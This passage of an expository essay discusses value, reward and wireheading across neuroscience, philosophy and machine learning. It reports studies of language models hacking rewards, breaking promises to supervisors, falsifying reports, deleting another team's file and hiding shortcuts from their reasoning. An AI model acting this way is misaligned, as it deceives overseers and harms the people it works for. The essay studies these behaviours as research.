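Some of the neural evidence is therefore ambiguous. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, showed monkeys two options in succession. When the second appeared, many neurons signalled the difference in value. That signal could come from a brain that stores both values and calculates the difference, or from one that has only a policy of this kind, which would already contain the difference.

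The mouse doesn't need to know how good its cage is while it is choosing between food and water. But the first time someone put it in a corridor between the two cages, it would need to know this to choose well. If it had stored a value for each cage and knew which door led where, it could go straight to the comfortable one. It would have to learn by trying the doors if it had only its two policies for choosing between food and water.

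Hayden and Niv cite an experiment similar to the corridor. People learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When later offered the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair, they tended to pick the one from the losing pair. This is a bad choice if they had stored the options' values, but it makes sense if they had learned only what to pick within each pair. The result isn't conclusive, because a learner that stored values could make the same mistake if it got extra reward for picking the better of two options, as in Molinaro and Collins's model.

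In another experiment, people saw after each choice what reward each of the two options had given. Their behaviour and brain signals suggested that they adjusted their preferences for the two options in opposite directions. A policy learner has to do this, because its probabilities of choosing each option must add up to 1, but someone estimating each option's value separately has no reason to.

### Values that last for one lesson

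An agent that doesn't consult values when it acts may still need them when it learns. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, make this point about policy-gradient methods, the main family of algorithms that learn policies directly. These methods adjust the policy in whichever direction most increases the expected return J. That direction is

∇J = E[Q(s, a) ∇ ln π(a | s)]

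The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase. In words, the agent makes each action it took more likely, in proportion to that action's value.

In the simplest version, the agent uses the return it received as its estimate of Q. If drinking the coffee in the earlier example brings a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the return from grinding the beans is 0.9, so grinding becomes more likely. If the agent used only the immediate reward of 0, it would never learn to grind. Immediate reward is enough only in tasks where each choice leads straight to its outcome and has no effect on what comes later. Many laboratory experiments are like that, and Fox and Loewenstein suspect that this has led people to think policy-gradient methods do without value.

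They call the 0.9 a "volatile" value because the policy learner uses it for one update and then discards it. A value learner stores its values and works out its policy afresh each time. The policy learner may have fewer parameters for a researcher to fit, but it has to remember everything it did until the outcome arrives, whereas the value learner can update after every step.

Some policy learners keep only a fading record of recent actions and strengthen all of them when a reward comes. Fox and Loewenstein concede that these learners don't represent value directly, but add that a mathematical transformation could recover it. By that standard many things would count as representing value, so the claim that every policy learner needs values seems slightly too strong.

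Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, answers the critics partly by distinguishing a common currency used in deciding from one used in learning. An ordinary policy-gradient learner has only the second. The actor-critic model, which Hayden and Niv offer as an example of direct policy learning, is even closer to the standard view because it stores a value for each state, though not for each option, and uses these values to calculate prediction errors. If dopamine neurons carry the TD error, the brain must store something like these state values. Hayden and Niv also accept that an agent needs different rewards in the same units to add them up.

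So the critics have a good case against the idea that an agent looks up a stored value for each option whenever it chooses, but a much weaker case for doing without value altogether. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, holds that minds represent states of affairs as better or worse, as well as representing facts. A policy learner fits that description while it is learning. It's less clear that it still does once it has settled on strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0.

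Fox and Loewenstein trace the need for value to the goal theorists give the agent, maximizing expected discounted reward. Animals may not discount in the standard way, and they may care about risk as well as expected reward. If so, the usual value function may not exist for them, and switching to a policy learner would not fix the model.

### Meat or dairy?

Aronowitz argues that some of an agent's values lie in how it divides up its choices and its time, rather than in its stored numbers or its policy. Masha, an atheist, still plans lunch by asking "meat or dairy?" and divides her days at sunset instead of midnight. Aronowitz argues that these divisions are part of what Masha values, and that she is therefore ambivalent about the religious life she has left.

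The obvious alternative is that the way an agent divides up possibilities only reflects its values. Aronowitz illustrates this with a robot that has to escape from hedge mazes quickly. Its designer first fixes the rewards and then looks for the best map, scoring each one by how good a plan it allows minus a penalty for using it. A detailed three-dimensional map might allow a plan worth 10 with a penalty of 4, and a floor plan might allow one worth 9 with a penalty of 1. The floor plan scores higher, 8 to 6. A hedge-trimming robot would need a map that shows heights. An observer could guess each robot's job from its map, but only because the designer had chosen the map to suit the job.

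People's divisions have other sources. In one study that Aronowitz cites, French speakers watching films were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which fits the tendency in French to use a new verb for each stage of a movement. Masha's divisions come from beliefs she has given up. Redrawing them every time her values changed would take a lot of effort, and she might change her mind again.

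These divisions may just be habits of description. Nobody thinks that the French speakers value turning corners, for example, so showing that a division doesn't come from someone's present values isn't enough to show that it is a value. Showing that it affects what she does isn't enough either, because an out-of-date map also affects where a driver ends up. Aronowitz knows of no experiment that has looked for people's past values in the way they now divide up their options.

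One could test Masha by pointing out the habit and offering her a cheeseburger. If she laughs and eats it, asking "meat or dairy?" was only a habit. If she would rather pay a little extra for a plain burger, she still values the separation, but an ordinary reward function could represent that. This seems to leave nothing for the division itself to explain.

Aronowitz's example of Hamza is more convincing. Hamza always chooses whichever option is best for birds. When he buys windows, he sorts them into single-pane and double-pane, although he knows that a visible coating matters more to birds. If he kept making mistakes like this for years, it would be reasonable to wonder how much he cared about birds, since caring about something partly means paying attention to it. The example supports the idea that failing to draw a distinction can reveal a lack of concern. It gives less support to the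 claim that Masha, who draws a distinction without any feeling for it, is still concerned.

Aronowitz also imagines Zaid, who picks up his brother's distinctions about birds by spending time with him. She thinks having them gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds, though she isn't sure others will share the intuition. It seems at least as reasonable for him to conclude that he has learned a lot about birds.

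### Predicted success in language models

Researchers can't easily inspect Masha's internal states, but they can record and change every internal number in an artificial network. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) looks for stored values in language models, which write an answer one piece of text at a time. At each layer, such a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, and the paper calls each position in the list a neuron.

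One study defined the value of an unfinished answer as the probability that the model would get the question right. The researchers then trained a small separate network, called a probe, to estimate this probability from the model's internal numbers. The probe did about as well when they kept only the inputs it relied on most, fewer than 1 percent of the total. They called these inputs "value neurons".

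The probe's predictions were only moderately good before the model began to answer. Given one question the model would get right and one it would get wrong, the probe scored the first higher about 67 percent of the time, averaged over four models and two tests. Guessing would give 50 percent, and using only question length gave 62 percent. By the end of the answer, the probe's figure was mostly above 80 percent.

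Xu and colleagues then set the top 1 percent of value neurons to zero, one layer at a time, in a model that normally scored 75.2 percent on a mathematics test. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of neurons chosen in four other ways: at random, with a probe trained to predict the next piece of text, by the size of their weights, and with Wanda, a standard method for finding a network's most important parts. The table gives the model's score in each case.

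| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-text probe | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 73.4 |

Zeroing value neurons in layer 2 also cut the model's scores on two other reasoning tests, by 40 and 16 percentage points. On two tests of factual recall, one score rose by 4 points and the other fell by 3. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons are specifically connected with reward. But almost any kind of damage could hurt long answers more than short ones. If the damage gave each step a 0.5 percent chance of going wrong, 98 percent of five-step answers would be free of these errors, compared with 37 percent of 200-step answers.

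Xu and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary. They note that probes trained on different sets of answers might pick out different neurons. The value neurons might also overlap with positions in the list that have unusually large numbers, and zeroing those positions could wreck the model's calculations whatever the positions represented.

They also looked for "dopamine neurons", which respond when the chance of success changes. After each paragraph of an answer, they had the model finish the answer several times and counted how often it succeeded. If the success rate rose from 20 to 70 percent, that paragraph had an error of +0.5. A small set of neurons predicted the larger errors, those above 0.3 in either direction. One neuron's activity peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

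These predictions helped the models score higher on the mathematics test. The models wrote four versions of each paragraph, and keeping the one that the dopamine probe scored highest led to an average of 72.3 percent, compared with 66.1 percent when the choice was random.

### A forecast or a value?

In reinforcement learning, value is defined as the expected reward under the current policy, so the name "value neurons" is technically correct if being right counts as the reward. But Xu and colleagues chose to count it that way. They could have used the same method to look for neurons that predict whether an answer will be long, and finding them would not show that the model valued length, because a system can predict an outcome without valuing it.

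Xu and colleagues use the soft-optimal equation to explain why a capable model might contain value information, but the equation gives that idea only limited support. It links the policy to the difference between an action's value and the state's value, so the policy does not determine the state's value itself. A model could write good answers without any estimate of how likely it was to succeed.

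For the same reason, the drop to 1.2 percent is almost too large to be explained by the loss of a value estimate alone. A student who lost all sense of how well she was doing would check her work badly and give up at the wrong times, but she could still multiply. Either the model uses its estimate at nearly every step, or these neurons also have other functions. The second seems more likely, given the caveat about unusually large numbers.

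The comparison with dopamine is also incomplete. Steinberg and colleagues showed that a burst of dopamine at the right moment makes a rat learn. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers, so its "dopamine neurons" cause no learning at that point. In the experiment with four versions of each paragraph, the researchers' program read the signal and used it to choose among them.

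To find out whether the model uses the signal as a value, researchers could raise it artificially during a bad line of reasoning and see whether the model persists with it. If the only effect is that the model expresses more confidence when asked how it is doing, the signal is probably a forecast. They could also ask the model to play a pupil who gets every sum wrong. If the signal rises as the model writes a convincing wrong answer, it tracks whatever the model is trying to do at the time. If it falls, it tracks correctness, which a model can predict even if training hasn't made it aim to be correct.

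## What an agent trained on reward comes to want

Neurons that forecast success, like the ones Xu and colleagues found in language models, don't reveal what a system is aiming at. Two agents could go through the same training, earn the same rewards and come away with different aims. (To "want" something here means only to choose it reliably when one knows what the options will do. It implies nothing about feelings.)

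If an animal gets a reward signal whenever it tastes sugar, and the sweet foods around it are also the healthy ones, it might come to want the signal, the sugar that causes it, or the health that sugar has so far indicated. Its behaviour would look the same in each case until somebody offered it a choice between a button that produces the signal directly, sugar containing a drug that blocks the signal, and a bitter vegetable that is healthier than the sugar. An animal that wanted the signal would press the button, one that wanted sugar would eat the sugar, and one that wanted health would eat the vegetable.

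### The wireheading argument

Pressing the button would be wireheading, which means acting to produce the reward signal without the outcomes it was meant to track. The name refers to animals that press a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire. The argument that capable artificial agents will do something similar has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training makes an agent choose whatever it expects to bring the largest total of reward signals.
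2. Controlling the mechanism that produces the signals would bring a larger total than doing the task.
3. A sufficiently capable agent will realise this and be able to act on it.
4. So the agent will take control of the mechanism and stop doing the task.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each piece of rubbish it puts in a bin, and manages ten pieces an hour. If it could press its own reward button once a second, it would get 3,600 an hour. People who work on AI safety worry about this because the robot would also have a reason to stop anyone from taking the button away.

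The second premise is usually true, and the third depends on the agent and on how well its designers protect the button. Most of the dispute is about the first premise, which is true by definition of some theoretical agents, such as AIXI, which always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, accepts that AIXI would wirehead but denies that AIXI is a guide to agents that learn by trial and error.

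### Turner's reply

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, starts from the policy-gradient methods that developers use to train many modern systems. In these methods, reward controls how the learning algorithm changes the policy, but reward need not appear in the resulting policy.

Turner's example is eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". Thoughts about reward get stronger only if they were among the thoughts that led to the pizza. Someone who had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry" would become a little more interested in reward for its own sake, but most people think about the pizza. (Turner admits in a footnote that most people would still choose the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure,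 unless they were very hungry. That suggests some interest in an inner result, though the evidence on "liking" and "wanting" is a warning against treating pleasure and the reward signal as the same thing.)

Training has strengthened whatever processing led the robot to pick up rubbish. If the robot later learns what the button does, it can work out that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press buttons, and so lead it to pick up less rubbish. A robot that wants tidy streets therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much as a parent who wants to look after her children has a reason not to try heroin.

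Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy that maximizes reward, but they typically require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would cross the world to take cocaine if it was rewarding enough. Real agents never try most of the actions open to them. If the robot presses the button on one decision in a million, it has only about a 1 percent chance of pressing it at all in 10,000 decisions. But a single press could have a large effect, so Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can understand the consequences.

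Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that these agents need not want reward, because training selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected animals for their fitness, but hardly any of them try to maximize it.

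### Whether reward wins in the end

Commenting on Turner's post, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, objected that once an agent understands the world well, the strategy "do what I expect to be rewarded" will usually earn more reward than "try to complete the task", so training should favour the first strategy. Lukas Finnveden added that this holds whenever the reward differs slightly but regularly from any other goal, as it would with human raters, who make mistakes.

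A small difference in reward can eventually change which strategy an agent favors. Suppose a coding agent earns an average reward of 0.95 when it simply tries to write good programs and 0.97 when it works out what its grader checks. In one simple learning rule, each update shifts the logarithm of the odds toward the second strategy by the learning rate times the difference in reward, which is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 for a learning rate of 0.1. If the agent starts out a thousand times less likely to use the second strategy than the first, the two become equally likely after about 3,450 updates.

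Turner asked why an agent would come to care about reward rather than, say, the blue walls of the room it was trained in. These objections imply that it would do so because reward is present in every training task, whereas the blue walls are present in only one. Turner grants that broad training might strengthen an agent's thoughts about reward for this reason.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might behave, replied to Finnveden that other features of training could outweigh such a small advantage. He also thought that an agent that already wanted to complete tasks and understood its situation might avoid experiences that would change what it wanted. But he would weaken Turner's conclusion from "the agent won't try to maximize reward" to "the agent won't necessarily try".

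A different problem, raised by Jacob Cannell, is that an agent clever enough to predict how a reward would change it could also predict the reward, and would surely pursue it. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because an agent can predict a reward without ranking its plans by it. A person can predict that heroin would be extremely rewarding and still not want any.

Part of Turner's 2022 case was the assumption that an agent would learn to want other things before it had any idea of reward. Turner has since given up that assumption because language models learn about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, from their training text before reinforcement learning begins. In a later post, *2025 Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than before, though still not the default.

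Turner is right that nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes the first premise true. The objections show how it could become true during long training, if the reward keeps differing from the task in ways an agent can predict.

### Reward as evidence

The reward signal could also be evidence about the agent's goal, rather than the goal itself or just a training device. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx defends this view, called "evidentialism", in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026). The paper begins with a puzzle. In standard reinforcement learning, the same number corrects the agent's value estimates and is what the agent tries to obtain. In people, it is hard to find anything that could do both. A teaching signal has to be simple enough to be innate, like a response to calories, but people also try to prove theorems and bring up happy children.

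One existing answer, which de Font-Reaulx calls nativism, identifies reward with the innate signals that primary reinforcers produce. On this view, science and love are only ways of getting food, sex and safety. It also implies that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced the signals. Yet people regard compulsive behaviour of this kind, such as endlessly scrolling through bad news, as a problem and can sometimes resist it.

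The rival answer, which de Font-Reaulx finds in the work of Juechems and Summerfield and of Molinaro and Collins, is that reward consists in achieving the goals a person has acquired. This leads to a regress, because learning a goal from reward would then require an earlier goal. It also treats proving Goldbach's conjecture (an old claim about prime numbers) as the same kind of thing as getting calories, though the two play very different roles in anyone's psychology.

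The objections to nativism work only if people want whatever their learning algorithm tends to maximize, and Turner denies this. A nativist could agree with Turner that innate signals teach people what to want without being what they want. Evidentialism also makes this distinction, but it adds a hidden quantity, "basic value", that the signals are evidence of. De Font-Reaulx compares this to sight, in which the brain uses the light reaching the retina as evidence to estimate how far away a tree is.

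### A hidden value parameter

In de Font-Reaulx's formal model, a hidden parameter θ (theta) fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The agent never sees θ. After each step it receives an observation o, which is more likely under some values of θ than others, and it updates its beliefs b by Bayes' rule:

b_new(θ) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × b_old(θ)

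Its estimate of a state's value is an average over all the possible parameters, weighted by how strongly it believes in each:

V(s) = Σ_θ b(θ) V*_θ(s)

Here V*_θ(s) is the highest expected return from s, measured in basic value, if θ were the true parameter. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which the observation always equals the basic value.

An agent doesn't need Bayes' rule to learn in this setting. It can put the observation where the reward would go in the TD error:

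δ = o + γV(s′) − V(s)

If θ* is the true parameter, the estimates still converge on the right values provided that the signal is correct on average:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

The usual technical conditions also apply, including a separate estimate for each state. If a meal with a basic value of 2 produces a signal of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, the errors cancel out on average. Bias does harm when it favours some options over others, but a constant bias can leave the ranking of the states unchanged. For example, in a task that never ends, a signal that is 0.1 too high at every step, with γ at 0.9, makes every estimate 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 too high.

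Sugar is de Font-Reaulx's example of this failure. Suppose basic value is healthy eating and the signal is sweetness. The table shows a TD learner with a learning rate of 0.5 and initial estimates of 0. The learner eats each food repeatedly, and nothing follows each meal.

| Food | Basic value | Signal | Estimate after one meal | Estimate after three meals | Estimate after many meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
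| Doughnut | −1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.63 | 3 |
| Lentils | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1 |

The lentils are better by 3, but the learner comes to prefer the doughnut by 2. Eating more doughnuts makes the mistake worse.

A Bayesian learner can avoid the mistake, but only if she considers that sweetness may be misleading. Suppose she thinks a doughnut is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1, an average of 1, and that it would taste equally sweet either way. She then learns nothing about its value by eating it. If she reads that it has 600 calories, and thinks that figure is nine times as likely for an unhealthy food, the probability that it is worth 3 falls to 10 percent. Her estimate of its value becomes 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.6, and she no longer wants it. De Font-Reaulx uses a similar example to show how reflection can change what someone wants without any new reward.

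The same reasoning is meant to rule out wireheading. An agent that knows a signal came from a button would learn nothing about basic value from it, so pressing the button would be like forging evidence to fool itself. But this depends on the Bayesian version of the model. In the TD version, the button's signal enters the formula like any other, so the agent learns to press the button.

De Font-Reaulx compares an artificial signal to an optical illusion that people can discount once they know its source. But someone who knows that two lines are the same length can easily act on that knowledge, however different they look, whereas people who know exactly why a drug feels good often find it very hard to stop taking it. Perhaps brains use both kinds of learning, in which case the drug user's reflective estimate of what she wants differs from her TD estimate.

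### What fixes the hidden value?

The doughnut example assumes that the true target is health. If the target were sweetness, the same signals would be accurate, and the learner who ate doughnuts every day would be making no mistake. So evidentialists need to explain what makes one target the true one.

De Font-Reaulx answers that basic value is defined by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. It need not exist outside the mind. Imagine Kurt, who organises his life around holiness. Psychologists could explain everything he does even if nothing is holy. This definition answers the worry that evidentialism requires objective values, but it makes "misleading" harder to define. If there is no holiness, no signal can be right on average about how holy something is, and Kurt's estimates have nothing to converge on.

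Evolution selects for fitness, but the rewards it produces need not measure fitness accurately. In the foraging simulation by Singh, Lewis and Barto, the best reward function penalized thirst even though thirst had no direct effect on fitness. This reward was a biased measure of fitness at each step, but it worked best because the agent had limited time to learn.

According to a mathematical result in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, problems in which reward depends on something the agent cannot perceive are in general impossible to learn, even if the agent can never make an irreversible mistake. An evidentialist agent therefore has to start with assumptions about how its signals relate to basic value. De Font-Reaulx's model takes these assumptions as given, in the form of the probabilities P(o | s, a, s′, θ).

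John Wentworth and David Lorell make a similar claim in *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*. They hold that people's brains model the world as if it contained something called "my values" and treat reward as evidence about it. Their example is someone disgusted by the thought of eating escamoles (ant larvae). The disgust might come from her values or from an innate aversion to insects. Suppose each cause independently has a 50 percent chance of being present, and either would be enough to disgust her. Feeling disgust raises the probability that eating larvae is against her values to 0.5/0.75, or 67 percent. If she then learns that she has the innate aversion, the probability falls back to 50 percent, because the aversion already explains the disgust.

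Wentworth and Lorell allow that a person's values may change over time, unlike the fixed basic value in de Font-Reaulx's account. They also accept that there may be no values "out there" to discover. They compare values to an apple in a computer-generated video. The apple isn't real, but a viewer can still predict that a spot on its skin will be there a moment later, and if half the screen turns blue, she will blame the television rather than the apple.

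A commenter objected that if there is no real apple, nothing makes the blue half a fault instead of part of the picture. Someone who stops enjoying singing when she is ill could say that illness is distorting her rewards, or that she values singing only when she is well. De Font-Reaulx faces the same difficulty. Another commenter preferred to say that a teenager who drops a grand theory of life has changed her values, not discovered what they were all along. Evidentialism may describe how people think about their values, but it doesn't follow that they are discovering anything.

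The idea works better in engineering, where the hidden parameter can belong to someone other than the agent. De Font-Reaulx cites two examples. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a robot tries to maximize a person's reward function without knowing what it is, and treats her behavior as evidence. If she always takes the stairs, the robot might infer that she wants exercise or dislikes lifts. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues studied corrupted reward channels, where the agent sees a reward that may differ from the true one, for example because a sensor is broken. They showed that no agent can do well without some assumptions about where the errors are, though being able to check one source of information against another helps. In both cases, a person's preferences or a designer's intentions fix the target, so "misleading" has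 a clear meaning.

### A bad reward function or a bad value function

In the cases so far, an agent wants the wrong thing because of its reward signal. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes separates this from errors in the agent's learned value function. Many agents, probably including people, judge a plan before they carry it out. The reward function can't be used at that stage, because it only scores what has already happened. The agent has to use its value function, which may be wrong about situations unlike any it has met.

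A standard example is a video-game agent rewarded for collecting a coin. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues recall that the agent learned to run to the right instead, because the coin was always at the right-hand end in training. The reward function was fine, but the agent generalized badly from it. The agent would have behaved the same way if a programmer had mistakenly rewarded it for reaching the right-hand end. The two cases lead to different behaviour only if training continues with the coin in new places and the agent explores enough to find it.

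| What earns the reward | What the agent learned to value | When the coin first moves | After more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | The coin | Collects the coin | Collects the coin |
| The coin | The right-hand end | Runs past the coin | Learns to collect the coin |
| The right-hand end | The right-hand end | Runs past the coin | Runs past the coin |
| The right-hand end | The coin | Collects the coin | Learns to run past it |

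In the last row two errors cancel, and further training makes the agent worse from the designer's point of view. Byrnes gives a similar example of someone who avoids an addictive drug. Her brain would produce a large reward if she took it, but her value function already ranks taking it as bad, so she never does. Some people with addictions also take medicines such as naltrexone, which change how rewarding the drug is. Byrnes describes this as editing one's own reward function to agree with one's value function. That is admirable in a person, but it would alarm a programmer relying on the reward function to control an artificial agent.

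The remedies for the two failures conflict. More training corrects a value function that has generalized badly, but it also fits the value function more closely to any mistakes in the reward function. Byrnes thinks stopping training early is too crude to work by itself. Correcting the agent afterwards is not always possible, because some plans, such as changing the reward function, need to succeed only once.

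### How often language models cheat

Reward hacking, or scoring well in a way the designer did not intend, is common enough in language models that companies now measure it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results that the safety firm Gray Swan published in December 2026. Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic developed the seven models with the lowest rates.

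Such a wide range suggests that training on reward doesn't have to produce an agent that cheats. But the rates are weak evidence of what the models want. A model that wanted only a high score, and expected the graders to catch any cheating, would behave as well as one that wanted to do the job properly.

Turner argues that in nearly all known reward hacking, models find unintended solutions, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program, rather than pursue the reward signal itself. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude by stages to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, though a model might leave its reward function alone for many reasons, including earlier training to behave well.

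Some readers doubted that the distinction matters in practice, since a model that will do anything to pass the tests is a problem whether or not it cares about the reward number. Another reader replied that the distinction affects what designers should do, because protecting the machinery that produces the number becomes much more important if a model wants the number itself.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

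Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested motives more directly. A model that wants to please its grader (the program that scores its work in training) and one that wants to do what its developers intend will act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers changed what models believed about the grader.

Simply telling a model what the grader likes doesn't work well, because capable models often suspect a test. Instead, the researchers trained each model on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks. One copy of the model read that the grader rewards a certain coding style, such as single quotation marks, while users prefer the opposite. Another copy read the reverse. The researchers then compared how often each copy used the style:

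gap = rate(grader rewards it, users don't want it) − rate(users want it, grader doesn't reward it)

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences because, in early trials, models that read about one party's preferences tended to assume the others shared them.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this model had learned its role less well than the others.

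They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. The gap changed much less when the documents set users against leadership, or either of them against an invented European law.

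In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
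| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both sets of documents mention honesty often, and both made the early snapshot more honest, so the gaps are more informative than the individual percentages. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of Turner's view, in which training strengthens only the habits that led to reward. The late snapshot kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed would be rewarded, which is much closer to Christiano's prediction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, describes a late snapshot that answered 4 when it was asked for a random odd number and stray text indicated that a grader would reward even ones.

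Seeking a grader's approval is still some way from wireheading. As Højmark and colleagues point out, their measure cannot distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. An evidentialist could add that the model may treat the grader's verdict as evidence of what counts as good work. The experiment rules out only the narrower possibility that the model used the grader as a guide to what users or leaders want. To test the broader one, researchers would have to offer a model a higher score that it knew the grader had given by mistake.

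Reward hacking seems connected to this tendency. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained two models to cheat. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2. A model could also learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without any general tendency to favour its grader.

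Some evidence also comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 represents its grader internally, sometimes without mentioning the grader. When researchers pushed the model's internal activity away from that representation, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This makes it unlikely that the representation was only a forecast the model never used.

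### The same reward with different lessons

What a model comes to want seems to depend on how it understands the behaviour that earned the reward, as well as on the reward itself. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others, from Anthropic, among the evidence that models trained to cheat on their tasks also behave worse in unrelated situations. One partial remedy is "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable. The model can take the same shortcut for the same reward, but it is less likely to generalize to other bad behaviour, presumably because it is no longer learning to go against what people want from it. Højmark and colleagues warn that models trained this way can still generalize badly.

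In Byrnes's terms, changing the instructions improves how the value function generalizes without correcting the reward function. A mistake in the reward function could also teach the wrong lesson. For example, if a developer penalized a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning but not for taking them, the model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while taking as many as before.

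The evidence from language models fits several possible goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who thinks a model might come to want reward should take closely related goals just as seriously. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes comparing such goals by whether pursuing them would cause training to preserve them. An agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible in the distant future might keep that goal, because it would have a reason to earn high scores now in order to gain influence later. An agent that wanted a bigger number in the log files might not keep its goal. If it changed that number but not the one the learning algorithm used, training would not reinforce the behavior.

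## Building agents whose rewards come from inside

A model that seeks its grader's approval depends on a reward from outside. Some researchers have instead tried to build agents whose internal state determines their reward. Such an agent might be rewarded for learning something, being confident in its answers or keeping its battery charged. Some researchers also want to give the agent a body that it could lose. In every case, a designer still writes the rule for the reward, and people disagree about whether the resulting values can belong to the agent.

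### Curiosity

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes how he developed a reward for curiosity. His 1990 version rewarded an agent for its prediction errors, on the assumption that a large error meant there was something to learn. But such an agent could watch random static forever, because it would never learn to predict the static and would keep being rewarded for its errors. In 1991 he began rewarding improvements in prediction instead.

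Schmidhuber measures improvement in bits. The agent keeps a record of everything it has observed and looks for patterns that let it store the record more compactly:

curiosity reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Suppose an agent watches a light that is on or off at each of 100 moments. The table gives plausible numbers for three lights.

| What the light does | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward for prediction error | Reward for progress |
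|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays off | 5 | 5 | Almost none | 0 |
| Follows a pattern the agent hasn't noticed yet | 100 | 20 | High until the agent learns the pattern | 80 |
| Goes on and off at random | 100 | 100 | High for ever | 0 |

The reward for progress gives the agent no reason to stay in a dark room or in front of static. It also ends once the agent has learned the pattern. Schmidhuber noticed a similar response in himself while learning to juggle in front of a mirror, where he saw "an idiotic grin" on his face whenever he improved. A 1995 version rewarded the agent for how much each observation changed its beliefs, which the information term in active inference also measures.

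The curiosity reward can explain why an agent explores, but not why it would want anything else. A robot with no other reward would recharge its battery only to keep learning. Schmidhuber accepts that most systems also have outside problems to solve, and adds the curiosity reward to an ordinary one. He sets aside the possibility that curiosity is harmful.

### Confidence instead of a grade

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained language models using only their own confidence as a reward. At each point in an answer, a model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. "Self-certainty" measures how far those probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the whole answer. With V possible pieces and probabilities p₁ to p_V, the score at one point is

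−(1/V) Σⱼ ln(V pⱼ)

If there were only two possible pieces, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0, 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 would score 1.61. The score is the same whether the more likely piece is right or wrong.

The method, Intuitor, has the model write seven answers to each mathematics problem and trains it to favor the ones it is more confident in, without checking them against the correct answers. The table shows the percentage scores of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, after different kinds of training on the same problems.

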